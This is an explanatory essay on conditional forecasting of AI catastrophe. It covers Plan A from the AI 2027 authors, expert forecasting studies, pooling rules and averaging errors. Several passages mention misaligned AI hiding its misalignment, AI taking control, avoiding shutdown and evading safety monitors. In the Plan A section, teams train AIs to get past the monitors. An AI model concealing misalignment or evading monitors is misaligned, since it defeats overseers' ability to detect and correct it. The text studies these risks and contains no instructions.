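If a newspaper in 2029 reported that the United States and China had signed the deal, readers would also learn that AI hadn't already advanced beyond human control and that the two governments could cooperate on something difficult. The first would be good news to anyone who, like Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. Both facts would make a catastrophe less likely even if the deal itself did nothing. But readers might also suspect that something frightening had prompted the deal, which would make a catastrophe more likely.

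A campaigner deciding whether to promote Plan A needs a different estimate: the risk if the campaign succeeded in a world that would otherwise have rejected the plan. The scenario partly resembles this case, because its writers changed American decisions to see what would follow. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably.

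But the story changes more than the decision to sign, because America also keeps making good choices for a decade. Kokotajlo thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely cause is regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake. A government that signed under pressure, with regulators no better than today's, would face a higher risk than the government in the story.

The deal would also have to last. Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia survived for decades before they were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo's second most likely failure is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

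About ten of the war games tested adoption more directly. The organisers told the players at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, and left them to work out the details. Because the agreement didn't arise from play, the players' wisdom or fear couldn't explain both it and the result. These games went much better on average than the ordinary ones. In roughly two of them, however, the players restricted computing power without making research public, learned little about alignment, and lost control after a new American administration removed the limits.

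Ten games are weak evidence about the real world, especially when the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. But stipulating the agreement is a good way to separate the effect of a plan from the circumstances that would lead to it, and forecasters could do the same when asking each other for probabilities.

Kokotajlo probably means the 15% as an estimate of the risk if we choose to adopt Plan A, because he uses it to compare the plan with the alternatives, all of which he considers worse. But the summary's wording, "conditional on Plan A", could equally mean the risk once we observe that the plan has been adopted. Until somebody clarifies which is meant, it is safest to read the figure as the risk under a competent government, and to expect a higher risk if a reluctant government adopts the plan.

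The best available measure of the plan's benefit is the gap between Lifland's estimates of 28% for Plan A and 75% for Plan D, because both come from the same forecaster and cover the same outcome from the same starting date. Kokotajlo's 70%, given in another interview, is for a different event. Hamamoto explains that it was the chance of a very large catastrophe in which AI takes control, though many people took it to be the chance of human extinction.

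Another complaint, which thezvi lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that the scenario mixes realistic prediction with aspiration. Kokotajlo accepts that it could have been clearer, and some details are partly recommendation and partly prediction. For example, the plan recommends paying citizens a dividend from AI and sharing some of it abroad. In the story, foreigners get much less than Americans, which the authors expect but would not choose.

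### Asking groups for conditional forecasts

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop to find policies that would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced, whether one developer or several led, and how much companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed developments that would make each world more likely and ranked them by importance. The organisers then matched the top twenty or so with policies that the American government or the leading companies might adopt, and wrote forecasting questions about them.

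About 20 people took part, in teams that mixed AI experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster. Only five or six people forecast on a typical question, and Metaculus warned that the median answers weren't very resilient. One pair of forecasts about computer hardware policies covered whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. To count, a developer had to have used at least about a tenth of the computing power behind the first transformative AI. The medians were 51% and 68%, and the lower figure is presumably for a world with the policies.

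The policies would not necessarily cut the chance by 17 percentage points, because forecasters may have inferred other things about the world from learning of the policies. For example, in the workshop's story of a lasting pause, terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians in five countries, several of whom kill themselves. The scandal leads to an international treaty limiting AI training. A forecaster asked about a world with a pause could reasonably assume that it had also suffered an attack like this.

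In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute looked for better conditions to use in forecasts. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and asked which earlier events would most change their minds about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of extinction with and without some of these events. On average, the questions that would resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

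### Sceptics and concerned experts

The institute has also tested whether conditional forecasts can explain why people disagree so much about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

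They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over a large and prosperous human population wouldn't count as a catastrophe, so these figures can't be used directly in the running example.

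The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave growing public and political attention to AI risk as the reason.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by about 2030 would change their minds about 2100. A crux needs three numbers, which are the chance of the event and the risk with and without it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who starts at 25% and thinks a certain event 20% likely. The event would lower the person's estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates have to average out at the starting one:

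0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

This is a useful check on any set of conditional forecasts. A person who says the risk is 10% overall, but 15% with a slowdown and 20% without one, has made a mistake somewhere.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned expert, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy, which people often argue about, were weaker cruxes.

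The two groups also tended to care about different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of danger than to theory. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 looks like the sort they had in mind, although it may not meet the exact terms of any question in the study.

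Both groups expected AI to be better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. If only such AI could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each group's median forecast of catastrophe by these figures gives roughly the risk if it arrives. That comes to about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, which leaves the disagreement almost unchanged. In terms of branches, the groups mostly agreed about the weight of a long-run version of O and disagreed about what happens inside the other branches.

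A longer deadline and a broader outcome did much more to bring the groups together. When the researchers asked about extinction or large falls in population or well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the concerned group expected this in about 2045. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing, which a forecast with a single deadline of 2100 would not have shown.

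The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how opinion divides more widely. It also tested only conditions that people could observe within about seven years. Conditions such as "the first AI able to automate AI research is misaligned, and nobody notices" might explain more, but nobody would know for certain when they had come true.

Lifland's comparison of plans is in some ways a successor to these exercises, but everyone who gave estimates had helped write the scenario, and none was a sceptic of the kind Rosenberg and colleagues recruited. Even they disagree when they assume the same plan. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of the chance of takeover under Plan D, the race at nearly full speed, range from 45% for Greenblatt to 90% for Kokotajlo.

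## Combining the branches into an overall probability

The rule used on the two-branch tree, multiplying along each path and adding up the results, works for any number of branches. Mathematicians call it the law of total probability. For branches B₁ to Bₙ that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, it looks like this:

P(C) = P(B₁) × P(C | B₁) + P(B₂) × P(C | B₂) + … + P(Bₙ) × P(C | Bₙ)

The law works because every catastrophe happens in exactly one branch. If two branches overlapped, the sum would count some catastrophes twice, and it would miss any catastrophe that no branch covered.

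### The total for the running example

The running example already has a weight and a conditional forecast for each branch, all of them illustrative.

| Branch | Weight | Chance of catastrophe | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (aligned) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 11% |
| D (detected) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 24% |
| H (hidden) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.1050 | 63% |
| O (other) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0030 | 2% |
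| Total | 1.00 | | 0.1655 | 100% |

The overall probability in this illustrative case is 16.6%. Readers can use the decimal to check the arithmetic, but the inputs are only precise enough to support "about one in six."

H, the branch with hidden misalignment, is the least likely of the four at 15%, but it accounts for 63% of the total probability of catastrophe. Someone who learned only that a catastrophe had happened should therefore put the probability of hidden misalignment at 63%.

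Branch A is the most likely, and its chance of catastrophe is 5%. A forecaster who pictures only that branch will estimate the overall probability at around 5%, less than a third of the correct figure. This mistake is easy to make because the most likely future is often the first one that comes to mind.

Leaving out O gives the chance of catastrophe if an AI able to automate AI research arrives by the end of 2035. The other three products add up to 0.1625, and dividing by their combined weight of 0.70 gives 23%. (The two-branch tree also gave 23%, by coincidence.) Two people who quote 17% and 23% may therefore agree on every estimate, if the one who quotes 23% is assuming that the system arrives.

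### Which inputs matter most

The total depends on the three estimates behind the weights and the four conditional forecasts. Changing one of these inputs at a time, with the others fixed, is a simple way to see which ones matter. The ranges below are illustrative guesses at how far a reasonable person might move each input.

| Input | Value in the example | Range tried | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
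| *g*, chance that the AI is aligned | 0.50 | 0.80 to 0.20 | 9% to 24% |
| Chance of catastrophe in D | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 14% to 23% |
| *a*, chance that the AI arrives by the end of 2035 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 12% to 21% |
| *r*, chance that people recognise misalignment in time | 0.57 | 0.80 to 0.30 | 13% to 21% |
| Chance of catastrophe in H | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 12% to 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe in A | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 15% to 20% |
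| Chance of catastrophe in O | 0.01 | 0 to 0.05 | 16% to 18% |

The chance of alignment affects the total most, largely because it has the widest range, and it is probably the least understood input. H supplies most of the total, but the chance of catastrophe in H ranks only fifth among the inputs by effect. Changing a branch's conditional forecast by ten percentage points moves the total by a tenth of the branch's weight, which is 1.5 points for H and 3.5 points for A. A forecaster with a day for research would do better to study *g*, or what happens after people detect a problem, than how bad hidden misalignment would be.

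Changing one input at a time can understate the range of possible totals, because inputs may move together. A developer in a hurry is less likely to align its AI and less likely to notice that it has failed. Lowering *g* to 0.20 adds about 7.7 points to the total, and lowering *r* to 0.30 adds about 4.8. Making both changes at once gives a total of 32%, compared with 29% from adding the separate increases, because the weaker monitoring then applies to a larger number of misaligned systems.

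### A total from published estimates

Published estimates seldom come as a complete set of branches. For *AI 2040*, the authors' chances that something like Plan A happens range from 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% if it does. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", which fits 5% as well as it fits 20%. Neither figure covers the futures without Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, so suppose, for illustration, that the risk in all those other futures is 60%. The totals at the two ends of the range are:

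0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.58

0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.51

Making Plan A four times as likely lowers the total by only about seven percentage points. The assumed 60% affects the total much more. If Plan A has a 10% chance, lowering that 60% to 40% reduces the total from 56% to 38%.

Lifland's takeover risks for Plans A to D, together with the authors' ranges for how likely each plan is, come closer to covering every branch. The midpoints of those ranges add up to 89.5%, leaving 10.5% for everything else. That remainder would include Plan S, an option Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours in which governments shut down AI development.

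Multiplying the midpoints by Lifland's risks and adding the products gives 54%. The total would stay at 54% if the remaining futures carried no risk and rise to 65% if they all ended in a takeover. The assumed 60% was therefore not far from what the group's own figures imply, although Lifland was estimating the chance of a misaligned takeover and Kokotajlo the chance of a total catastrophe.

The choice of weights affects the total less than the authors' disagreement about the risks does. If the five plans covered every possibility, any set of weights within the authors' ranges would give a total between 56% and 65%. Their risk estimates for Plan D alone, the race at nearly full speed, run from 45% to 90%. With a weight of 37.5% on that plan, using the highest estimate instead of the lowest raises the total by 17 points.

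These totals leave out any takeover before early 2029, because Lifland's risk estimates assume that somebody attempts a plan from that point. The plans also overlap. Kokotajlo explained that a government might begin with Plan B, C or D, or might negotiate with China first and fall back on one of them if the talks failed. Adding up the branches therefore requires a rule for classifying futures in which America seeks a deal, fails to get one and then races. Labelling each future by the last plan attempted would work, as long as the conditional forecasts used the same rule.

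### Averaging across possible worlds

Suppose there is a 50% chance that we live in a world where the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 50% chance that we live in one where it is 50%. In 100 such cases, we would expect 50 safer worlds with 0.5 catastrophes in total, and 50 more dangerous worlds with 25. The overall probability is therefore 25.5%, which is the arithmetic mean of 1% and 50%, as the law of total probability requires.

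Some people use the geometric mean instead, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it is √(0.01 × 0.50), or about 7%. An insurer who relied on this figure would charge $7 for a policy that pays $100 after a catastrophe, but would pay out $25.50 per policy on average.

Taking the geometric mean also gives inconsistent probabilities. The chances of catastrophe in the two worlds are 1% and 50%, and their geometric mean is about 7%. The chances of avoiding catastrophe are 99% and 50%, and their geometric mean is about 70%. These two results should add up to 100%, but they add up to 77%.

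Very safe worlds also have far too much influence on a geometric mean. In the running example, a geometric mean that used the branch weights would give 6% instead of 16.6%. Suppose the forecaster then lowered the estimated risk in O from 1% to 0.1%. The correct total would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because O contributed almost nothing to it. The geometric mean would fall by half, to 3%. If the risk in O were exactly zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, however dangerous the other branches were.

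### Averaging across people

Combining the probabilities of several people is a different problem, and here the right rule is disputed. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is called linear pooling. Some forecasters prefer logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of their odds and converts the result back into a probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. For *n* people with equal say, the two rules are:

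Linear: p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Logarithmic: p / (1 − p) = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling can matter a great deal when people disagree about small probabilities. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. Linear pooling of the two gives 10%, and logarithmic pooling gives 1.7%.

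One argument for linear pooling is that people's disagreement can be about which world we live in. If someone believes that either the sceptic or the concerned expert has the right model, but can't tell which, then the two people represent two possible worlds, and only the arithmetic mean combines their probabilities correctly.

Linear pooling also gives the same answer however finely people divide up the outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One divides this into 9% for extinction and 1% for loss of control without extinction, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their 10% figures gives 10% under either the linear or the logarithmic rule. But pooling all three outcomes separately by the logarithmic rule, and rescaling them to add up to 100%, gives about 3% for each kind of catastrophe and 6% for the two together, even though both forecasters put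 the total at 10%. This is awkward for branching forecasts because they divide the future into separate outcomes.

The main argument for logarithmic pooling concerns new evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, and both then learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the first should move to 9% and the second to 91%.

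| Order | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Each person updates, then pool | 50% | 50% |
| Pool, then update the result | 77% | 50% |

The order makes no difference with the logarithmic rule, and it seems odd for it to matter. A defender of linear pooling can reply that the forecaster who said 50% now deserves more weight, having considered such evidence much more likely. If the weights are adjusted for this, the linear rule gives 77% in either order.

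The logarithmic rule is also more sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If the typical sceptic had said 1% instead of 0.12%, the linear result would have stayed at roughly 10%, while the logarithmic one would have risen from 1.7% to 4.8%. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptic has good reasons for the lower figure, which is a much stronger claim than 1%. But a small number typed without much thought can also change the result substantially, and a single answer of zero makes the whole pool zero.

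Logarithmic pooling is probably the better default for a few forecasters of similar skill who have thought carefully about the same question. Linear pooling is safer when forecasters hold rival theories, or when some answers may be careless. When the two rules give results as far apart as 10% and 1.7%, a report should include both, along with the original estimates.

### Dissolving AI Risk

*Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) shows what can happen when an analysis confuses differences between possible worlds with differences between people's opinions. The essay uses a survey of 42 people interested in existential risk, who were asked about a future AI that escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. They answered six questions about steps toward that outcome, such as whether alignment would be hard and whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power. Each question assumed that the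 earlier steps had happened.

The author then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty were 50% or more. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%. The essay's headline figure, the geometric mean of their odds, was 1.6%.

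The difference between 1.6% and 9.65% mattered because the author was entering a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The fund put the risk at about 15% and had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans. Only the lower figure was below that threshold.

Much of the author's case rests on how probabilities multiply. If four steps have a 60% chance each and a fifth has a 10% chance, the chance of all five is about 1%. Adding a sixth step with a 100% chance leaves the total at about 1%, so a high estimate for one step can't make up for a low estimate for another. People who multiply one best guess for each step overlook how many combinations of estimates include a low one. The author concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where this risk is below 3%.

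The author also borrowed an argument from the Fermi paradox. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations if it came up heads, and none if it came up tails. The average is five billion, but that is a poor guide to what we will observe, because there is a 50% chance of seeing none.

Readers objected that a risk, unlike a number of civilisations, is already a probability. If a fair coin decided between a 3% risk and a 33% risk, the chance of catastrophe would be the average, 18%. One reader found that the essay's own results contradicted its headline figure of 1.6%. About 7.6% of the artificial forecasts gave a risk above 35%. If that share is the chance of living in such a dangerous world, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so the total can't be 1.6%.

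The author accepted that the arithmetic mean was right for coins but saw no principled reason to prefer it here, because the 5,000 figures were built from people's forecasts, and the geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to pool forecasts. The author also thought the argument about means was a distraction, since the essay was about the spread of possible risks, which a single figure doesn't show.

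The spread may well matter for decisions, but the defence of 1.6% doesn't work, because the author treats the artificial forecasts as possible worlds when saying that we probably live in a safe one, and as people's opinions when taking their geometric mean. The overall probability is 9.65% if they are worlds, and if they are opinions, we can't infer which world we live in from half of them being below 3%. They aren't really opinions, because a computer assembled them from the answers of different people. By the author's own account, almost every actual respondent put the risk above 1.6%.

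Two other features of the method push the figure down. A few very low answers have a large effect, and the geometric figure rose to about 7% when the author removed the lowest tenth. Long chains of questions also produce small numbers when people give middling answers to avoid overconfidence. Someone who answers 50% to six questions arrives at 1.6% (0.5⁶), whatever the questions are about.

A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so a survey based on it gives at best a lower limit on the probability of disaster. The author replied that critics who believed in other routes should publish models of them. This is a fair reply, since hardly anyone had done so at the time.

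One critic suggested a sensible order for analyzing surveys of this kind. An analyst would first pool the experts' answers, using the geometric mean if that seems best, then use the pooled answers to describe the possible worlds and how likely each is, and finally take the arithmetic mean across those worlds. This keeps averaging across experts separate from averaging across worlds, but pooling the answers to each question independently creates another problem.

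### Keeping each forecaster's numbers together

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI is 90% likely to be misaligned, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. Another thinks it is 10% likely to be misaligned, with a 90% chance of catastrophe if it is. Both ignore other causes of catastrophe, so both put the overall chance at 9%. If someone averages their answers to each question, they get a 50% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance of catastrophe given misalignment, which multiply to 25%, far above the 9% that both forecasters gave.

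These two forecasters may not disagree. The first might count every flaw as misalignment, which makes misalignment common and mostly harmless. The second might use the word only for systems that would resist correction. Averaging the parts would then add 16 percentage points of risk only because the forecasters define misalignment differently.

The error can also go the other way. If one person answers 90% to both questions and another answers 10% to both, their totals are 81% and 1%, and the average is 41%. Averaging the parts again gives 25%. In general, with *m* for the chance of misalignment and *c* for the chance of catastrophe if it happens:

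average of (m × c) = (average of m) × (average of c) + covariance of m and c

The covariance measures whether people who give high answers to one question also give high answers to the other. It is −0.16 in the first case and +0.16 in the second. Averaging the parts separately is reliable only if the covariance is zero, and there is little reason to expect that, since people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next. *Dissolving AI Risk* had this problem too, because it picked each answer from a random person, which removes any correlation between answers. One reader noticed that multiplying each respondent's own answers together tended to give higher overall probabilities than the artificial forecasts did.

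The total built from Lifland's risks and his colleagues' weights has the same weakness. It isn't any one person's view, and if those who think a race is most likely also think it most dangerous, the average of their individual totals would be higher than this combined one.

This problem can be avoided by asking each forecaster for a complete tree, calculating each person's total, and pooling the totals. The same trees can also give a pooled risk for each branch that is consistent with the pooled total. In the first example, the average chance of misalignment followed by catastrophe is 9% and the average chance of misalignment is 50%, so the pooled risk in the misaligned branch is 9% / 50%, or 18%. This is closer to 10% than to 90% because the forecaster who put the risk at 10% thought misalignment was much more likely than the other forecaster did.

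### When failures go together

The same care is needed within a single forecaster's tree when a branch depends on several AI systems. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of building a misaligned AI. If their results are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If their results always match, it is 50%. In between, it depends on the correlation, written ρ, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for results that always match. With *p* as each developer's chance of failure:

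P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Guessing ρ directly is harder than thinking about what the developers have in common. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, so that each developer has a 90% chance of failing, and a 50% chance that it is easy, so that each has a 10% chance of failing. Each developer still has a 50% chance of failing overall. But the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%, and given that the first fails, the chance that the second also fails is 82%.

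| Event | Independent | Alignment is hard or easy for everyone | Always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two developers fail | 25% | 41% | 50% |
| At least one of two fails | 75% | 59% | 50% |
| All of five developers fail | 3% | 30% | 50% |
| At least one of five fails | 97% | 70% | 50% |

Correlation between alignment failures makes it more likely that every superintelligence is misaligned, but less likely that at least one is. Its effect on the probability of catastrophe therefore depends on how many failures a catastrophe requires. Correlation lowers that probability if one misaligned superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, and raises it if one aligned superintelligence can protect people from the others.

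As Lifland noted on AXRP, the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but only the Chinese AI is misaligned in the slowdown ending, so people die only when both are misaligned. The two failures are likely to be highly correlated because China stole the American model and both sides are under pressure to hurry. The slowdown reduces this correlation by giving the American side more time.

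Correlation also matters for safety measures. In Plan A, as Kokotajlo described it to 80,000 Hours, several AIs trained by different companies monitor every AI at work. As with repeated safety tests, extra monitors help only if their mistakes differ. If three monitors each miss 10% of sabotage attempts, all three will miss one attempt in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, and one in ten if they always miss the same attempts.

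The plan also has teams that train AIs to get past the monitors, so engineers can find and fix the weaknesses. Those trials could show how often all the monitors miss the same attempt. A forecaster needs that rate to estimate *r*, the chance that people recognise misalignment in time, and can't work it out from the monitors' separate scores.

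## What a single headline probability gets wrong

A correctly summed probability of one well-defined event has several uses. In the running example, the illustrative 16.6% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2035 is consistent with all the weights and conditional forecasts behind it. It also sets a fair price for a bet: to this forecaster, a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe is worth $16.55. Nobody could collect the money after human extinction, but the price still measures how strongly the forecaster believes a catastrophe will happen. A buyer doesn't need to know about the branches, because the ticket pays the same whichever branch the catastrophe happens in.

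People can also compare headline probabilities over time, as long as the event and the deadline stay the same. Suppose the forecaster says 17% now and 12% in 2030. The drop might reflect good news about AI, or only that fewer years are left before the deadline. A forecast for "the next ten years" wouldn't drop just because time had passed, since it always covers ten years.

Most mistakes come later, when someone uses the figure for a purpose that depends on the branches.

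### Averaging too early

Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is either 0 or 20%, with an equal chance of each, and stays the same from year to year. The average is 10% a year. Someone who uses that average for ten years gets a 65% chance of catastrophe:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The right answer is 45%. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no risk at all. In the other 50, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, which makes about 45 catastrophes:

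0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.45

The gap between the two methods grows with time.

| Years | Using the 10% average | Working out each world separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

Suppose half of the possible worlds are safe and the other half carry a 20% risk of catastrophe each year. The cumulative probability of catastrophe can never exceed 50%, because half of the worlds are safe. The average annual risk of 10% is correct only for the first year, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the world is one of the safe ones. By Bayes' theorem, ten such years would reduce the chance of being in a dangerous world from 50% to about 10%, and the risk for the eleventh year would be about 2%, even though nobody had made anything safer.

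Averaging too early can also give an answer that is too low. Suppose a company's computing power either stays the same or doubles every year, again with equal chances. The average growth is 50% a year, which would multiply its computing power by 7.6 in five years. But the two possible outcomes are 1 times and 32 times as much, which average 16.5. Both examples are cases of Jensen's inequality. Putting an average into a formula is guaranteed to give the average result only if the formula's graph is a straight line. The safe method is to finish the calculation in each branch and then average the results.

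The same thing happens with medians. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, describe two ways to get a date from their model of AI progress. They can set every input to its median and run the model once, or run it many times with random inputs and take the median of the results. The two methods sometimes give significantly different dates.

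The difference can be large. Suppose a technology needs three breakthroughs in a row, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, independently of the others. The median for each is one year, so a single run with median inputs gives three years. But the chance that all three take one year is only 22%. The most likely outcome is that exactly one breakthrough takes ten years, which gives a total of 12 years, and this is also the median total.

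### Planning for the average date

If superintelligence arrives in 2028 in one branch and 2040 in another, and both are equally likely, the mean date is 2034, which matches neither branch. A safety programme ready in 2034 would be six years too late in the first branch. In the second, its rules would be six years old by the time superintelligence arrived and might cover a kind of AI that nobody used any more.

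In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, gives the example of a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It should also start on the earthworks, in case there is time to finish them. Preparing for an eruption in about five years would leave the town with half-built earthworks and no evacuation plan if the eruption came early.

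The payoff table below illustrates the same point for AI. Each number is how many percentage points a plan would take off the chance of catastrophe. The numbers are invented, and every plan costs the same.

| Plan | If AI arrives in 2028 | If AI arrives in 2034 | If AI arrives in 2040 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures, ready by 2028 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium programme, ready by 2034 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
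| Long programme, ready by 2040 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Half on emergency measures, half on the long programme | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

The last column uses only the 2028 and 2040 results because those are the only possible dates in this example. Someone who planned for the average date would use the 2034 column and choose the medium programme, which has the worst expected result of the four. Splitting the budget has the best expected result, although it isn't the best plan for any single date. It does better than the average of the two plans it combines because the first money spent on a plan usually does the most good.

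In symbols, the expected result of a plan is:

E(plan) = P(2028) × (result in 2028) + P(2040) × (result in 2040)

No choice of probabilities for 2028 and 2040 would make the medium programme best. It would look much better if 2034 were likely, so whether planning for the average date is a mistake depends on how the probability is spread across dates. Summarising a forecast by its average is fairly safe when most of the probability is close to that average.

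Real forecasts for advanced AI are spread out and lopsided. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) examines Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

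Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms. The chance that this AI would arrive was 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Conditions could also differ between terms. Ord suggests that by 2035 there could be different leading companies and double-digit unemployment, and China could have a strong chip industry of its own.

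A single probability is enough for some plans, however. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about AI, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives only about a 20% chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. One number is enough here because the book's value depends mostly on whether AI transforms the world before the book has had its effect. Ord adds that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which is a reason to prefer quicker projects.

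### Two ways to reach 20%

Two forecasters can give the same headline probability of catastrophe but disagree about how likely AI is to be misaligned and how dangerous it would be if it were. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is misaligned, and that misaligned AI would certainly cause a catastrophe. Carl thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is misaligned, and a 25% chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. If both ignore other causes, they both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%.

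| What changes | Ruth's chance of catastrophe | Carl's chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Someone proves that the AI is misaligned | 100% | 25% |
| Someone proves that the AI is aligned | 0% | 0% |
| Misalignment becomes ten percentage points less likely | 10% | 17.5% |
| Misaligned AI becomes ten percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe | 18% | 12% |

Proof that AI is misaligned would be terrible news to Ruth, but Carl already expects misalignment. Ruth should also prefer to fund better training methods, because she thinks nothing can be done once AI is misaligned. Carl should prefer to fund monitoring and emergency controls, because he thinks AI will probably be misaligned whatever people do, but that people will usually cope.

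This comparison assumes that a ten-point improvement is equally hard for either number. Halving either the chance of misalignment or the danger of misaligned AI would bring both forecasts down to 10%. Someone choosing what to fund therefore also needs to know how much difference the work could make, which neither forecast includes.

Ruth and Carl might also disagree about a law banning the use of any AI that testers had shown to be misaligned. If the tests were perfect, the law would remove all the risk in both forecasts. But Ruth would expect it to stop one system in five and Carl four in five, so Carl would expect it to cost far more and companies to fight it much harder.

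The four-branch example adds a complication, because people can't react to misalignment unless they find out about it. If they find out in time, the future belongs in D, where the illustrative chance of catastrophe is 20%. That is only slightly above the 16.6% headline. Without knowing whether anyone would find out, the forecaster should expect a 41% chance of catastrophe from a misaligned system, because the average then includes H:

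(0.20 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.70) / (0.20 + 0.15) = 0.41

In this example, a public finding of misalignment would thus be much less alarming than misalignment itself, but nobody could work that out from the headline figure.

### What "p(doom)" refers to

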